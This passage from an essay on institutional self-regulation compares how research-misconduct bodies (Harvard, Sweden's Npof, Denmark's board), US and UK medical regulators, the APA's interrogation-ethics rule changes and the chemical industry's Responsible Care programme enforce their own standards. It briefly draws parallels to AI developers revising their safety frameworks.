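Some of these complaints are about normal practice. Confidentiality protects the accused as well as the university, and the federal rule also makes researchers prove a defence of honest error. The complaint about the data expert seems stronger, because the case depended on a forensic analysis that Harvard had paid for. An interim policy is also a concern if Harvard wrote it with a particular suspect in mind, because Harvard would then have controlled the rules as well as the investigation. Harvard has filed a counterclaim accusing Gino of giving investigators a doctored dataset, which she denies.

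In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed Gino's defamation claims, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino’s Defamation Charges Against Harvard* (2024), but let her breach of contract claim go ahead. She later added claims of sex discrimination and retaliation. At the end of August 2026 the judge had not yet ruled on Harvard's request to end the case without a trial.

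Gino's lawyers argue that five Harvard policies on tenure and research integrity are binding contracts, and that a court need not accept the university's own finding of misconduct. If they win, professors at other universities could also use their institutions' published procedures against them in court. In February 2026, a court upheld Harvard's discretion in denying tenure to another business professor, Benjamin Edelman. But Bloomberg Government's *Harvard Ex-Professor, Called Web Sheriff, Loses Tenure Case* (2026) notes that courts give universities this freedom "absent clear written promises", and Gino, unlike Edelman, already had tenure.

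### National boards in Sweden and Denmark

In 2020, four years after the Macchiarini documentary, Sweden moved judgments about research misconduct from its universities to a new national board, Npof. Until then each institution handled its own cases, and there was no common definition of misconduct. According to Npof's annual report, *Årlig rapport 2024* (2025), the government thought that institutions treated similar suspicions too differently and saw a conflict between investigating impartially and protecting their own reputations. A current or former judge chairs the board, and its other members are senior researchers.

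Universitetsläraren's *More found guilty of research misconduct* (2023) reports that the government had expected about 15 cases a year, but the board, Npof, received 46 in 2020. Universities may have been keeping more cases quiet than anyone realised, but the number may also be higher because anyone can complain directly to the board. Npof says that many of its cases stem from rivalry and personal conflict. In 2024 individuals brought 19 of the 32 new cases and research institutions brought 13.

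| Year | Misconduct found | All researchers cleared | Outside the board's remit | Findings as a share of cases judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 29% |
| 2021 | 2 | 23 | 7 | 8% |
| 2022 | 7 | 23 | 10 | 23% |
| 2023 | 9 | 23 | 14 | 28% |
| 2024 | 11 | 16 | 15 | 41% |

Over the five years, the board found misconduct in 33 of the 128 cases it judged, or about a quarter. The American universities' figure is two-thirds, but it covers only allegations that survived two earlier reviews, whereas Swedish institutions must refer a case if there is even a slight suspicion of misconduct. The lower Swedish figure therefore doesn't show that the board is more lenient. It is also unclear whether the board finds more misconduct than Swedish universities did before 2020, because the universities did not all use the same definition.

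Court rulings are a better test of the board's decisions. By the end of 2024 the courts had ruled on the substance of 12 appeals and agreed with the board in eight. In the other four they cleared some or all of the researchers the board had found guilty, and in some of these they found others guilty instead. They rejected another 20 appeals without ruling on their substance, essentially because only the accused, not complainants, can challenge a decision.

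The board's main difficulty has been finding experts. Its chair, Thomas Bull, wrote that Sweden has few active researchers in many fields, and that serving as an expert is laborious, does little for a career and may create conflict with colleagues. Sometimes nobody suitable in Sweden or the neighbouring countries would agree to help. Cases have taken longer as a result, which is hard on the accused, most of whom the board eventually clears.

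Denmark has judged research misconduct nationally since the 1990s, and a 2017 law set up its current board, led by a high court judge. The board's annual report, Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed's *Årsberetning 2025* (2026), lists seven new cases in 2025 and ten decisions on the merits. The board found misconduct in two of the ten, one involving plagiarism in a doctoral thesis and the other a paper with ten passages that an AI tool had invented, along with their references.

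The Danish definition leaves out some conduct that many academics would call cheating. In a case about another doctoral thesis, the board agreed that its author had plagiarised text in 38 places through at least gross negligence. It still found no misconduct, because the copying was mostly in a background chapter and mattered little to the research. It sent the thesis back to the university as a possible case of "questionable research practice", a lesser category that Danish institutions judge themselves.

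The board sent back five cases in this way in 2025. One was about a scientist who had reviewed a competitor's manuscripts and then published on the same subject. An expert had told the board that the analysis was not new, so the board found no misconduct but saw a possible conflict of interest. Praksisudvalget's *Årsberetning 2025* reports that the committee for lesser breaches found nothing questionable, since reviewers normally work in the same field as the authors. That seems reasonable, but an institution that wants to avoid trouble could dismiss such a case too easily, because it makes the final decision on anything that falls short of the national definition of misconduct.

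In Sweden, the board decides whether a researcher committed misconduct, but the institution that employs the researcher still decides how to respond. Institutions most often respond with training and information. Disciplinary measures are unusual, and are mostly spoken reprimands.

### Expertise and access

Universities argue that outsiders lack the knowledge and access to investigate properly. Both claims are plausible. The Swedish board's trouble with experts shows how hard specialised knowledge can be to find, and an employer can quickly copy a laboratory's hard drives and order its staff to cooperate. AI developers can make a similar case for testing their own models. When the American rule was being revised, some commenters wanted the department to drop a proposed section on using committees or other people to run misconduct proceedings, arguing that universities should be free to adopt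 best practices without regulatory oversight.

The argument from expertise is weaker for prominent cases. Stanford's trustees found five eminent scientists, Karolinska had Gerdin's opinion within about six months, and Data Colada noticed the problems in Gino's work without Harvard's help. Nearby experts are also likely to be the suspect's colleagues or rivals. Karolinska's problem in 2015 was that the decision-maker set aside the expert opinion he already had.

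Access is a better reason to involve the university, but it doesn't require the university to judge the case as well. Its staff could secure the data and then hand the file to somebody else, which is roughly what Swedish institutions now do. Sweden also lets a complainant bypass the university. In the United States, if a researcher takes an allegation to the Office of Research Integrity, the agency may send it back to her employer.

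The argument also depends on the university having kept the evidence. When Heckscher and colleagues asked about Macchiarini's research, his department could not fully account for the documentation and said this was because he and the rest of his group had left.

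## Medical regulators: whether a proven breach is punished

Swedish universities rarely go beyond a reprimand for research misconduct. State medical boards in the United States can impose a much heavier penalty by revoking a doctor's licence, which bars the doctor from practising in that state. But they often choose a lighter penalty, even when the doctor admits a serious offence.

### How an American board reaches a penalty

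Every state has at least one medical board, which licenses doctors, makes rules for them and punishes those who break the rules. Boards are part of state government, so they are formally outside enforcers, but doctors run most of them. Allensworth and Gallagher (2024), in *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, found that Rhode Island is the only state whose law does not give medical professionals a majority of the seats. The governor usually appoints the members, often after consulting the state's medical association. Members keep their regular jobs and receive little or no pay for board work. Licence fees fund most boards, which gives the doctors on them a personal reason to keep fees low and leaves little money for investigations.

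Boards also have some public members, who come from outside the profession. *Consumer background and composition on state medical boards* (Wojcieszak, 2021) found that public members hold at least a quarter of the votes on nearly half of the boards, and that more than half of public members have no measurable medical background.

A case normally begins with a complaint. A doctor who advises the board reads it, and if it seems to describe improper practice, investigators collect patient records and interview witnesses. Another doctor, or a panel that doctors dominate, then decides whether to go further. The board's lawyer can send a private warning or file formal charges. After filing charges, the lawyer usually tries to negotiate a settlement for the board to approve. If that fails, board members hold a hearing, decide what happened and choose the penalty. In some states a judge hears the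 evidence first, but the board still makes the final decision. A court can overturn a penalty on appeal but cannot make it heavier.

In Georgia, about 2% of complaints led to public discipline, and the board took about eight private actions for every public one. Many complaints are weak or mistaken, but the private actions suggest that the board saw some merit in a good number of those that didn't lead to public discipline.

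In July 2019, Tennessee's medical board heard an unusually clear case: Michael Lapaglia had pleaded guilty to two federal felonies, drug trafficking and health care fraud, and did not dispute the facts. He had sold prescriptions in another doctor's name for $300 each while he was on probation for an earlier drug offence and had no authority to prescribe controlled drugs himself. The board member who led the discussion was on his second day in the job. He had received a two-hour orientation but no copy of the rules. He said he had seen "someone who has a good heart". The panel gave Lapaglia his licence back with fewer restrictions than he had before.

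Allensworth and Gallagher chose this case because it supports their argument, so it cannot show what is typical, but they also counted the same board's decisions. From 2016 to 2020 the board found in 79 cases that a doctor had prescribed controlled drugs improperly, and in 52 of them it let the doctor keep practising. Some of these decisions may have been reasonable, because drug companies had misled doctors about the risks of opioids, and a doctor who believed them may have needed only retraining.

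### The spread between states

*Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, by Oshel and Steinbrook, compares 54 boards for Public Citizen, the consumer group that also counted hospital reports. It counts actions that clearly affect a doctor's ability to work, such as revoking, suspending or restricting a licence, but leaves out probation. The table shows six of the boards.

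| Board | Rank | Serious actions per 1,000 doctors per year | Average actions per year | Licensed doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 1 | 1.82 | 97 | 53,110 |
| Wisconsin | 3 | 1.49 | 48 | 32,165 |
| New York | 12 | 1.02 | 110 | 107,789 |
| California (main board) | 24 | 0.73 | 113 | 155,684 |
| Georgia | 53 | 0.24 | 10 | 41,659 |
| Indiana | 54 | 0.17 | 5 | 32,017 |

Ohio's rate was almost 11 times that of neighbouring Indiana. The national rate was 0.81, down from 0.92 in 2019–2021. Chance cannot explain Indiana's low figure, because its board took 16 serious actions over the three years and would have taken about 78 at the national rate.

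Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think that doctors are worse in one state than in another, so they attribute the differences in disciplinary rates to the boards. They did not measure misconduct, but their conclusion is plausible because some rates have changed faster than doctors' behaviour is likely to. Wisconsin's board took 14 serious actions in 2018 and 51 in 2022. Common Dreams (2010) listed it as the third worst for 2007–2009, although that ranking also counted probation.

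Some of the spread probably comes from how the rates are calculated. They are based on all licensed doctors, many of whom hold a licence in a state where they don't work. Tennessee's main board licensed about 24,000 doctors in 2020, but only about 17,000 doctors practised in the state in 2018. Boards also report late. Pennsylvania's two boards together reported 42 serious actions in 2021, 18 in 2022 and none in 2023, which looks more like a breakdown in enforcement or reporting than an improvement in doctors' conduct.

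A high rate is not necessarily good either, because a board could reach one by suspending doctors for trivial offences. A more informative measure is how boards treat doctors whom someone else has already judged dangerous.

### Doctors with a record

By the end of 2023, 9,837 American doctors had at least five malpractice payments on record since 1990. Three-quarters of them had never faced any board action, even a reprimand. But payments are an imprecise sign of incompetence, because insurers settle some weak claims to avoid a trial, and surgeons and obstetricians are sued more often than most doctors.

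Hospital sanctions are better evidence, because they usually come from colleagues who know the doctor's work. Oshel and Steinbrook counted 17,054 doctors whose right to treat patients a hospital or similar organisation had restricted or removed for more than 30 days. State boards had acted against 51.8% of them, and against 54.1% of the 933 whom hospitals had judged an immediate threat to health or safety. That difference is small enough to be chance. Some hospitals may have been wrong, and the figures leave out private warnings. Even so, one would expect boards to act much more often against the doctors whom colleagues consider most dangerous.

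Boards may not know about some of these sanctions. The National Practitioner Data Bank will notify a board of every new report on a doctor for $2.50 a year, but 32 boards had enrolled no doctors in 2023. Better information may not be enough, though, since Massachusetts had enrolled nearly all its doctors and still ranked 38th.

In sexual misconduct cases, boards have already established a breach, so missing information is a weaker excuse for leniency. Allensworth and Gallagher recount that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution identified about 2,400 doctors boards had disciplined for sexual misconduct and found that half were still practising. In Allensworth and Gallagher's own data, Tennessee's board revoked the licence in a third of such cases. Boards often require a chaperone instead, or limit which patients the doctor may see. One doctor whom a board had barred from treating women later lost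 his licence after a male patient accused him.

Allensworth and Gallagher trace some of this leniency to a model that the American Medical Association published in 1980. Under this model, doctors who commit misconduct are out of date, disabled by addiction, duped by patients or dishonest. Only dishonesty suggests that a doctor should be removed. The other explanations suggest education or treatment, which are inadequate responses to a doctor who trades prescriptions for sex.

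Doctors who returned to practice after a moderate or severe penalty were more than 20 times as likely to be disciplined as doctors with no record. Boards watch previously disciplined doctors more closely, which probably explains some of the difference. The risk they pose falls unevenly on patients, because a doctor with a bad record may find work only in places such as prisons, where patients cannot choose another doctor.

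### Lay members, money and political pressure

In the best available test, Lillvis and McGrath's *Directing Discipline* (2016), medical boards disciplined fewer doctors as their share of lay members rose. This is the opposite of what one would expect if doctors go easy on one another. *Directing Discipline* studied 65 boards from 1993 to 2006 and compared each board with itself over time, so permanent differences between states could not distort the result. Boards disciplined more doctors when they had more members per 1,000 doctors and when they were independent of other state agencies.

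An earlier study by Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen, whose data Lillvis and McGrath extended, also linked discipline to a board's independence and to its number of members and staff. It found no significant effect from a board having its own budget. Staff and members seem to matter more than who formally controls the money, which makes sense if the main limit on discipline is a board's capacity to investigate.

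The result for lay members is awkward for critics of self-regulation, but there are several possible explanations. Lay members may defer to the doctors beside them, or a state may add lay seats while making other changes that reduce discipline. Allensworth and Gallagher fairly object that until recently doctors had a majority on every board, so nobody could observe what happens when lay members can outvote them. Still, the evidence does not support the common remedy of adding a few public seats and changing nothing else.

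Oversight by politicians has a clearer effect. Lillvis and McGrath assumed that liberal legislatures want more regulation than conservative ones. When one party controlled both the legislature and the governorship, a typical liberal shift was associated with about 1.7 more disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors, or about 22 more a year for an average board. A similar conservative shift was associated with an equal drop. They detected no effect under divided government, probably because a board can ignore threatened legislation that the governor would veto. Outside enforcers can therefore strengthen or weaken discipline, depending on what they want.

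California's board came under this pressure in 2013, after the Los Angeles Times linked a very small group of doctors to 17% of the deaths from prescription drugs in southern California. Legislators threatened to dissolve the board and introduced a bill to move its disciplinary work to the attorney general. The board promised to fill its vacant posts and to look for reckless prescribers instead of waiting for complaints. It took 137 serious actions in 2017 but only 94 in 2023, so any effect of the threat may have faded.

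### Britain after the Shipman Inquiry

The GMC, which regulates British doctors, once worked much like an American board. Doctors elected most of its members, and it wrote the rules and judged doctors accused of breaking them. Its reform followed the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester who murdered at least 215 patients. The GMC had heard drug charges against him in 1976 and only gave him a warning, according to *Shipman Inquiry reprimands medical profession*.

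Janet Smith, the judge who led the public inquiry, cleared the GMC of blame for the deaths because nobody had told it that Shipman was dangerous (The Independent, *Shipman report finds doctors put own interests ahead of patients'*). But in December 2004 she criticised a culture that "focused too much on being fair to doctors" (The Irish Times, *Shipman report criticises UK medical watchdog*). She recommended that elected doctors lose their majority on the GMC. She also wanted an open competition for seats, according to a summary by the Health Professions Council (2005), another British regulator. The British Medical Association, which represents doctors, replied that changes since Shipman's conviction already justified letting the profession continue to regulate itself (4NI).

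The government went ahead with reform. Half of the GMC's members are now lay people, and the Privy Council, a formal body of government advisers, appoints all of them. After the GMC investigates a complaint, a doctor and a lay person must agree on what to do next. They send cases they consider serious to a separate tribunal service, which the GMC pays for but which answers to Parliament. A panel usually consists of a lawyer, a lay person and a doctor, all with paid training for the work. Public guidance sets out which penalties suit which offences.

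Tribunals now use the civil standard of proof, so the GMC only has to show that misconduct was more likely than not. Another body, the Professional Standards Authority, reviews every decision and can appeal to the High Court if a penalty seems too lenient. This power to appeal is probably the most important difference from the United States, where only the doctor can gain from an appeal.

These changes would not have stopped Shipman, since nobody had reported him. They deal with what happens after a complaint, and a tribunal still depends on someone being willing to make one.

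### Whether British penalties are heavier

Allensworth and Gallagher compared Tennessee's decisions from 2016 to 2020 with British tribunal decisions from 2019 and 2020. They classed a penalty as severe if it stopped the doctor from practising, even temporarily.

| Measure | Tennessee | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Severe penalty, all cases | 56% | 88% |
| Severe penalty, sexual misconduct | 67% | 95% |
| Severe penalty, fraud | 63% | 89% |
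| Licence revoked, 2016–2020 | 4.8% | 27.5% |
| Serious penalties in 2018 | 1 in 535 doctors | 1 in 1,300 doctors |
| Complaints in 2018 | 1 per 7 doctors | 1 per 30 doctors |

Revocation also lasts longer in Britain. A doctor must wait at least five years before applying to return, and in 2019 two of the 13 who applied succeeded.

The overall gap of 32 percentage points overstates the difference, because British tribunals see only the cases that the GMC considers serious. In 2023, 632 of the 842 cases that passed its first screening ended in private. Tennessee's figures probably include minor cases that would never have reached a British tribunal. The gap in sexual misconduct cases is harder to explain this way, since few of those are minor.

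Tennessee imposed more than twice as many serious penalties per doctor as Britain. Allensworth and Gallagher suggest that misconduct is more common in Tennessee, partly because American doctors can profit from selling prescriptions or performing unnecessary surgery. They also note that serious penalties were 2.3% of complaints in Britain and 1.3% in Tennessee. Both points are reasonable, but Americans may also complain more readily. The comparison is fairly good evidence that British tribunals are stricter once they have found serious misconduct. It cannot show how much Britain's reforms changed, because it does not compare Britain before and after them.

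### The cost to doctors

Stricter regulation also punishes more innocent people. Suppose ten doctors face charges, and the evidence makes each 60% likely to be guilty. Under the civil standard, a tribunal would find against all ten, and on average four would be innocent. Under the criminal standard, it would clear all ten, and on average six guilty doctors would go back to their patients. Neither result is acceptable, so there is good reason to spend more on investigations. But when the evidence is uncertain, a regulator still has to choose whether to risk harming doctors or patients.

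The process can also harm doctors before any finding. In its own review, the GMC counted 28 doctors who died by suicide or suspected suicide while under its procedures between 2005 and 2013. Some were already ill or addicted, so the figure does not show how many deaths the investigations caused. In *Learning from Tragedy, Keeping Patients Safe*, the UK Government warned against putting obstacles in the way of competent professionals. Lillvis and McGrath add that overzealous boards may cause shortages of doctors, raise costs, and punish people for conduct that has little to do with their medical skill.

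The burden may also fall more heavily on some groups. In 2019, research for the GMC found that employers were referring ethnic minority doctors to it at about twice the rate of white doctors. This means that some doctors face a career-threatening investigation for conduct that a manager might handle informally in someone else, though it does not prove that the individual complaints were false. A lay majority or a separate tribunal cannot correct this, because neither sees the doctors who were not referred.

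## The American Psychological Association: rewriting a rule under pressure

A medical board can spare a doctor by choosing a lighter penalty, but a professional association can also spare its members, or itself, by changing the rule so that their conduct no longer breaks it. The American Psychological Association (APA) faced this temptation after 2001, when some psychologists began helping the US military and the CIA interrogate prisoners. Its ethics code, drafted with other problems in mind, already contained a loophole.

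### Standard 1.02

The APA adopted a new code in August 2002. Standard 1.02 covered conflicts between the code and "law, regulations, or other governing legal authority". Psychologists had to make their commitment to the code known and try to resolve the conflict. If that failed, they could obey the law or the authority's order without violating the code. The 1992 code had required psychologists to try to resolve such conflicts but had not given them this permission.

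The APA had ordinary reasons for the change. A court may order a therapist to hand over a patient's records, for example, and if the association punished her for obeying, she would have no acceptable choice. The code's introduction limited the permission to what was "in keeping with basic principles of human rights", but the standard itself, the part the APA could enforce, had no such limit.

Critics later called Standard 1.02 a "Nuremberg defense", after the Nazi defendants who said they had only followed orders. The fullest account of its origins is by Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015), lawyers hired by the APA's own board, in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, usually called the Hoffman report. They found that the drafters made the meaningful changes before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and were not trying to help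 interrogators. Someone raised the Nuremberg problem with APA officials during the revision, but the officials failed to follow it up.

Three weeks before the APA adopted the code, Justice Department lawyers secretly gave the CIA a very narrow definition of torture. Under that definition, an interrogation could be cruel and still have official legal approval. A standard meant for subpoenas therefore let the government decide what a psychologist could do in an interrogation.

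### The 2005 task force

In late 2004 The New York Times and other outlets reported that psychologists had assisted in abusive interrogations. In February 2005 the APA's board set up a task force to examine whether the ethics code "adequately addresses" national security work, according to the APA's *Report of the Presidential Task Force on Psychological Ethics and National Security* (2005).

The task force had ten members, nine of whom could vote. Six of the nine were on the payroll of the military or intelligence agencies, according to Common Dreams' *Dismantling the Master's House* (2012), an account by critics of the APA. The six included two army psychologists, Morgan Banks and Larry James. A third army psychologist, Debra Dunivin, was not on the task force but proposed people for it. Her husband, Russ Newman, was a senior APA executive who took part in the process. Another APA employee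 tried to raise this conflict of interest before the board chose the members, without success.

Military psychologists had a good claim to be on the task force because they knew the work and most of their colleagues didn't, but that hardly justified giving a majority of the seats to people who worked for the military or intelligence agencies.

The task force met for three days in June 2005 and issued 12 guidelines. The guidelines barred psychologists from taking part in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, but allowed them to consult on interrogations. Psychologists were to "strive to ensure" that their methods were safe, legal, ethical and effective. Less than a week later, the board used its emergency powers to adopt the guidelines as official policy.

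The guidelines interpreted the code without changing its text, so the board could adopt them by itself. A change to the code would have needed a vote of the Council of Representatives, the APA's governing body. The APA then gave its members the impression that the Council had agreed, although the Council had not voted to approve the task force's report. *APA Interrogation Policies*, a web page that compares the association's statements with what happened, quotes a press release announcing that the Council had "endorsed" the report and an article by the APA's president repeating the claim.

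### What the Hoffman report found

The APA defended its policy for years. In 2014 James Risen, a New York Times reporter, accused it in a book of colluding with the government to support torture. The board responded by hiring David Hoffman, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, to investigate. The APA opened its files to his team, which interviewed 148 people and reported in July 2015.

They concluded that Stephen Behnke, the APA's ethics director, had worked closely and confidentially with Banks before, during and after the task force's meetings. They also concluded that the two men wanted guidelines that restricted the Defense Department no more than its own rules did. Some task force members from outside the department pushed for definitions based on the Geneva Conventions, but the other members rejected these definitions. An earlier draft would have barred psychologists from techniques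 that intentionally caused psychological distress, though with a large loophole. The final version replaced that prohibition with wording that a Defense Department official had handwritten.

Hoffman and colleagues found that the cooperation continued for about three more years. Behnke regularly cleared the APA's position and public statements with a senior army psychologist, and he worked as a contractor training psychologists who advised interrogators. He and other officials also tried to defeat Council resolutions that would have kept psychologists out of interrogations at Guantánamo Bay.

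According to the lawyers, APA officials acted mainly to please the Defense Department, which had given psychology substantial benefits and was then deciding how deeply psychologists could remain involved in intelligence work. The officials also wanted good publicity and unrestricted growth for the profession in this area. The lawyers found many emails about influence and messaging but little discussion of the right ethical position.

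The report is more restrained than many of its summaries about what officials knew. The lawyers concluded that APA officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided finding out more, but did not find that the officials knew about the programme of "enhanced" interrogation. The concealment model predicts such avoidance from leaders who would rather not face a choice. The lawyers also found no evidence that the APA's ties to the CIA, which were substantial from 2001 to 2004, had affected the task force's conclusions.

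Finally, the lawyers found that the APA had mishandled ethics complaints against prominent national security psychologists, including James, to protect them from censure. In December 2013 the APA had also closed, without charges, a complaint against John Leso, a former army psychologist who had advised on interrogations at Guantánamo. Behnke's office both advised on what the code allowed and handled complaints that members had broken it. An official who had spent years defending a policy would have found it awkward to pursue a member who relied on it.

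The APA accepted the findings almost immediately. A member of the committee that oversaw the review called them "deeply disturbing", as quoted in Pharmacy Times' *Independent Review Cites Collusion Among APA Individuals and Defense Department Officials*. The APA fired Behnke, forced two other employees to resign and pressured a fourth to retire early, according to The National Psychologist.

### The case against the report

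In October 2015 Banks, Dunivin, James and Newman, whom the report had accused, published a reply. It called Hoffman's key conclusion "demonstrably false" and said he had left out key documents, according to *Hoffman Report*, a page kept by the association's military psychologists (APA Division 19). Banks had already compared the report to a prosecutor's argument to a grand jury, which hears only one side.

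Their main argument is that by 2005 Defense Department policy already prohibited abusive interrogations, and that they had helped bring this about. If so, guidelines that matched the military's rules protected prisoners, and it was sensible to draft them with the people who wrote those rules. *"The Hoffman Report" Defamation Suit Filed Against APA and David Hoffman* (The Psychology Times, 2017) summarises the complaint, in which the plaintiffs say that they had tried to prevent abuse and that Hoffman portrayed them as protecting it. Hoffman's team thought the military's guidance was general and did not rule out techniques such as stress positions and sleep deprivation.

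The objectors also say that Hoffman began with a conclusion, relied on the APA's long-standing opponents, and refused to correct errors when they sent him further evidence. Some of this has a basis. Several of those opponents did supply documents, and the APA wanted the report by late June so that the Council could consider it in August. The lawyers acknowledged that more investigation might lead to new conclusions. But they interviewed many current and former APA employees and most of the defence and intelligence officials they approached, and much of their evidence came from emails the participants had written at the time.

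Banks, Dunivin, James, Newman and Behnke sued Hoffman, his firm and the APA for defamation in Ohio in February 2017. A judge there decided he lacked jurisdiction, and they sued again in Washington that August, according to The Psychology Times' *Hoffman Report Defamation Suit Continues in Washington DC* (2018). The complaint listed 219 statements as defamatory. Behnke's and Newman's employment contracts with the APA required them to take their claims to arbitration.

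In 2020 a trial judge dismissed the remaining claims, applying a local law against lawsuits meant to silence public debate. He treated the three military psychologists as public officials, who can win only by proving "actual malice", meaning that the defendants knew a statement was false or had serious doubts about it. *Banks, et al. v. Hoffman, et al* (2023), decided by a panel of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, reversed the dismissal, mainly because the panel thought the local law invalid. The full court set that ruling aside and upheld the law in November 2025, but it did not rule on the report's accuracy.

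In May 2026 the panel revived the case again. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which supports the defendants, explains that the panel focused on whether a reasonable juror could read a March 2005 guidance document for military psychologists as contradicting the report. The committee objects that an honest misreading of an ambiguous document is not actual malice. By June the defendants had asked the full court to rehear the case. More than nine years after the first suit, no court had decided whether the report was true.

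The courts may never decide whether the report is accurate. If the three psychologists have to prove actual malice, they could lose even if the report is mistaken. They might also win because of a few statements about them, which would not disprove most of the report's account of the APA.

The findings about the APA's procedure seem more secure than those about motive. Banks and James sat on the task force and Dunivin proposed members for it, as the appeal panel noted in its summary of the facts. The board adopted the guidelines without the Council. These would be poor ways to decide how a rule applies to the people it governs even if the plaintiffs are right about every military policy in force in 2005. Whether the guidelines made abuse more likely is harder to judge and depends heavily on the documents the two sides read differently.

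### How the members reversed the policy

In August 2007 the Council condemned specific interrogation techniques but rejected a proposal to keep psychologists out of interrogations at places like Guantánamo. Opponents of the policy then used a petition to put the question to all members. In September 2008 the members voted 8,792 to 6,157 that psychologists should not work where the authorities held people in violation of international law or the US Constitution, unless they worked for the prisoners or for an independent human rights group. The vote made this APA policy but did not add it to the ethics code, so the APA did not treat it as enforceable against members.

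The permission to follow the law in Standard 1.02 lasted longer. The Council had raised the standard's lack of a human rights limit in August 2005, and Hoffman's team concluded that APA officials obstructed a change. In February 2010, the Council amended the standard to remove the permission and state that psychologists could never use the standard "to justify or defend violating human rights". Physicians for Human Rights, which had campaigned for the amendment since 2006, welcomed it in *American Psychological Association Closes Loophole in Ethics Code* but called for further reform.

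In August 2015, a month after the Hoffman report, the Council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from taking part in any national security interrogation for the military or intelligence agencies. James cast the only vote against. The ban left psychologists free to work with the police in ordinary criminal cases. A year later the Council added an explicit prohibition on torture to the code itself.

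The 2015 ban affected the government's conduct. By the end of that year, the military had sharply reduced the work of psychologists at Guantánamo. According to APA Division 19, a senior Defense Department official wrote to the APA in January 2016 asking it to reconsider. The request suggests that the department expected psychologists to follow the rule.

The new policy also kept military psychologists from treating detainees. One reasonable objection was that a prisoner who needed care could lose access to the only psychologists on the base. Supporters of the restriction replied that a prisoner could not safely confide in someone who answered to his jailers. In 2018 the Council voted down a proposal to let military psychologists provide treatment again.

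### Four questions about an amendment

An outsider can judge a change to a code by asking who may propose it, whether it comes before or after the rule starts to bind, whether the issuer publishes its reasons, and who can block it. The same questions apply to the changes Anthropic and OpenAI have made to their safety frameworks.

| Change | Main source of the proposal | Who approved it | Effect |
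|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 1.02, 2002 | Task force revising the whole code | Council | Looser |
| Interrogation guidelines, 2005 | Task force with a military and intelligence majority | Board | Disputed |
| Detention sites, 2008 | Members' petition | Members | Stricter |
| Standard 1.02, 2010 | Council, after a campaign by critics | Council | Stricter |
| Interrogation ban, 2015 | Council, after the Hoffman report | Council | Stricter |

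Whoever proposes the text of a rule influences the result, because most people vote on the text in front of them. In 2005 the drafters came largely from the institutions that the guidelines might have restricted, and members who wanted stricter wording had to argue for it against a majority. The 2008 petition worked partly because the petitioners could put their own text to a vote without the staff's agreement. An issuer can still take advice from the people a rule would constrain, provided it discloses their interest and has someone else write the draft.

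The timing of a rule change is a limited guide to its motive. If Hoffman's reading is correct, the 2005 guidelines loosened the code just as it began to constrain conduct. But the APA settled the 2002 wording before the interrogations began and for unrelated reasons, though the wording was still dangerous. The most damaging failure seems to be the APA's delay in changing it once the danger was obvious. More than four years passed between the Council's first concern and the amendment, and throughout that time the APA could truthfully say that it was following its code.

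Publishing reasons makes this kind of delay and drafting harder to defend. The US health department publicly explained why it dropped several of its proposals on research misconduct, so anyone can examine and dispute its explanations. The APA published its guidelines but not the correspondence behind them, and most members learned about that correspondence ten years later. If the board had announced in 2005 that it wanted guidelines no stricter than the Defense Department's, members could have debated that aim. Published reasons may be incomplete or insincere, but an issuer that gives a false reason takes the additional risk that its emails will later show that the reason was false.

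The power to block is probably the strongest of these safeguards, but in 2005 the board bypassed it by treating the matter as an emergency. Nobody outside the APA had a veto like the one Parliament used over the Church of England's disciplinary law. An issuer could make such bypasses less of a problem by having emergency changes expire unless a wider body confirms them within a few months.

A veto can also keep a bad rule in place, as the Council's rejection of the stricter proposal did in 2007. Requiring outside consent only for changes that loosen a standard could avoid this, but somebody would have to decide which changes those are. The issuer will often describe a permissive text as strict, as APA officials did when they presented the 2005 guidelines to the public as a strong statement on human rights.

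## When self-applied standards hold

Several studies test whether institutions with a rule behave better than similar ones without it, which an inquiry into a scandal cannot do. Most of these studies cover industries where regulators collect data on pollution or accidents from every firm, whether or not it has signed a code.

Research on ordinary workplaces suggests that a code of conduct does little by itself. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) pooled more than 100 studies of unethical choices at work. It found no detectable effect of having a code after controlling for other features of the workplace, but people made fewer unethical choices where the employer enforced its code. Much of the data came from questionnaires, and honest employees may also rate their employers more favorably, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference.

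### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying how much. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not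 expelled anyone for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this worked by following 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Members owned about a third of the plants. Federal law required all the plants to report their toxic emissions, so the researchers could weight each chemical by its toxicity and compare each plant with others of its size and sector.

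Members improved more slowly than non-members, by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation a year. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but that test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Neither method showed members improving faster. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Most of the acceleration came from non-members, whose yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, compared with about two among members.

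Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to join the programme. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen" because it made good and bad companies look alike to outsiders. Their data also allow a more favourable explanation for members' slow improvement, which is that members may have reported their early emissions more carefully and had fewer easy reductions left. But if the programme had been changing members' behaviour much, some advantage should have been visible over six years.

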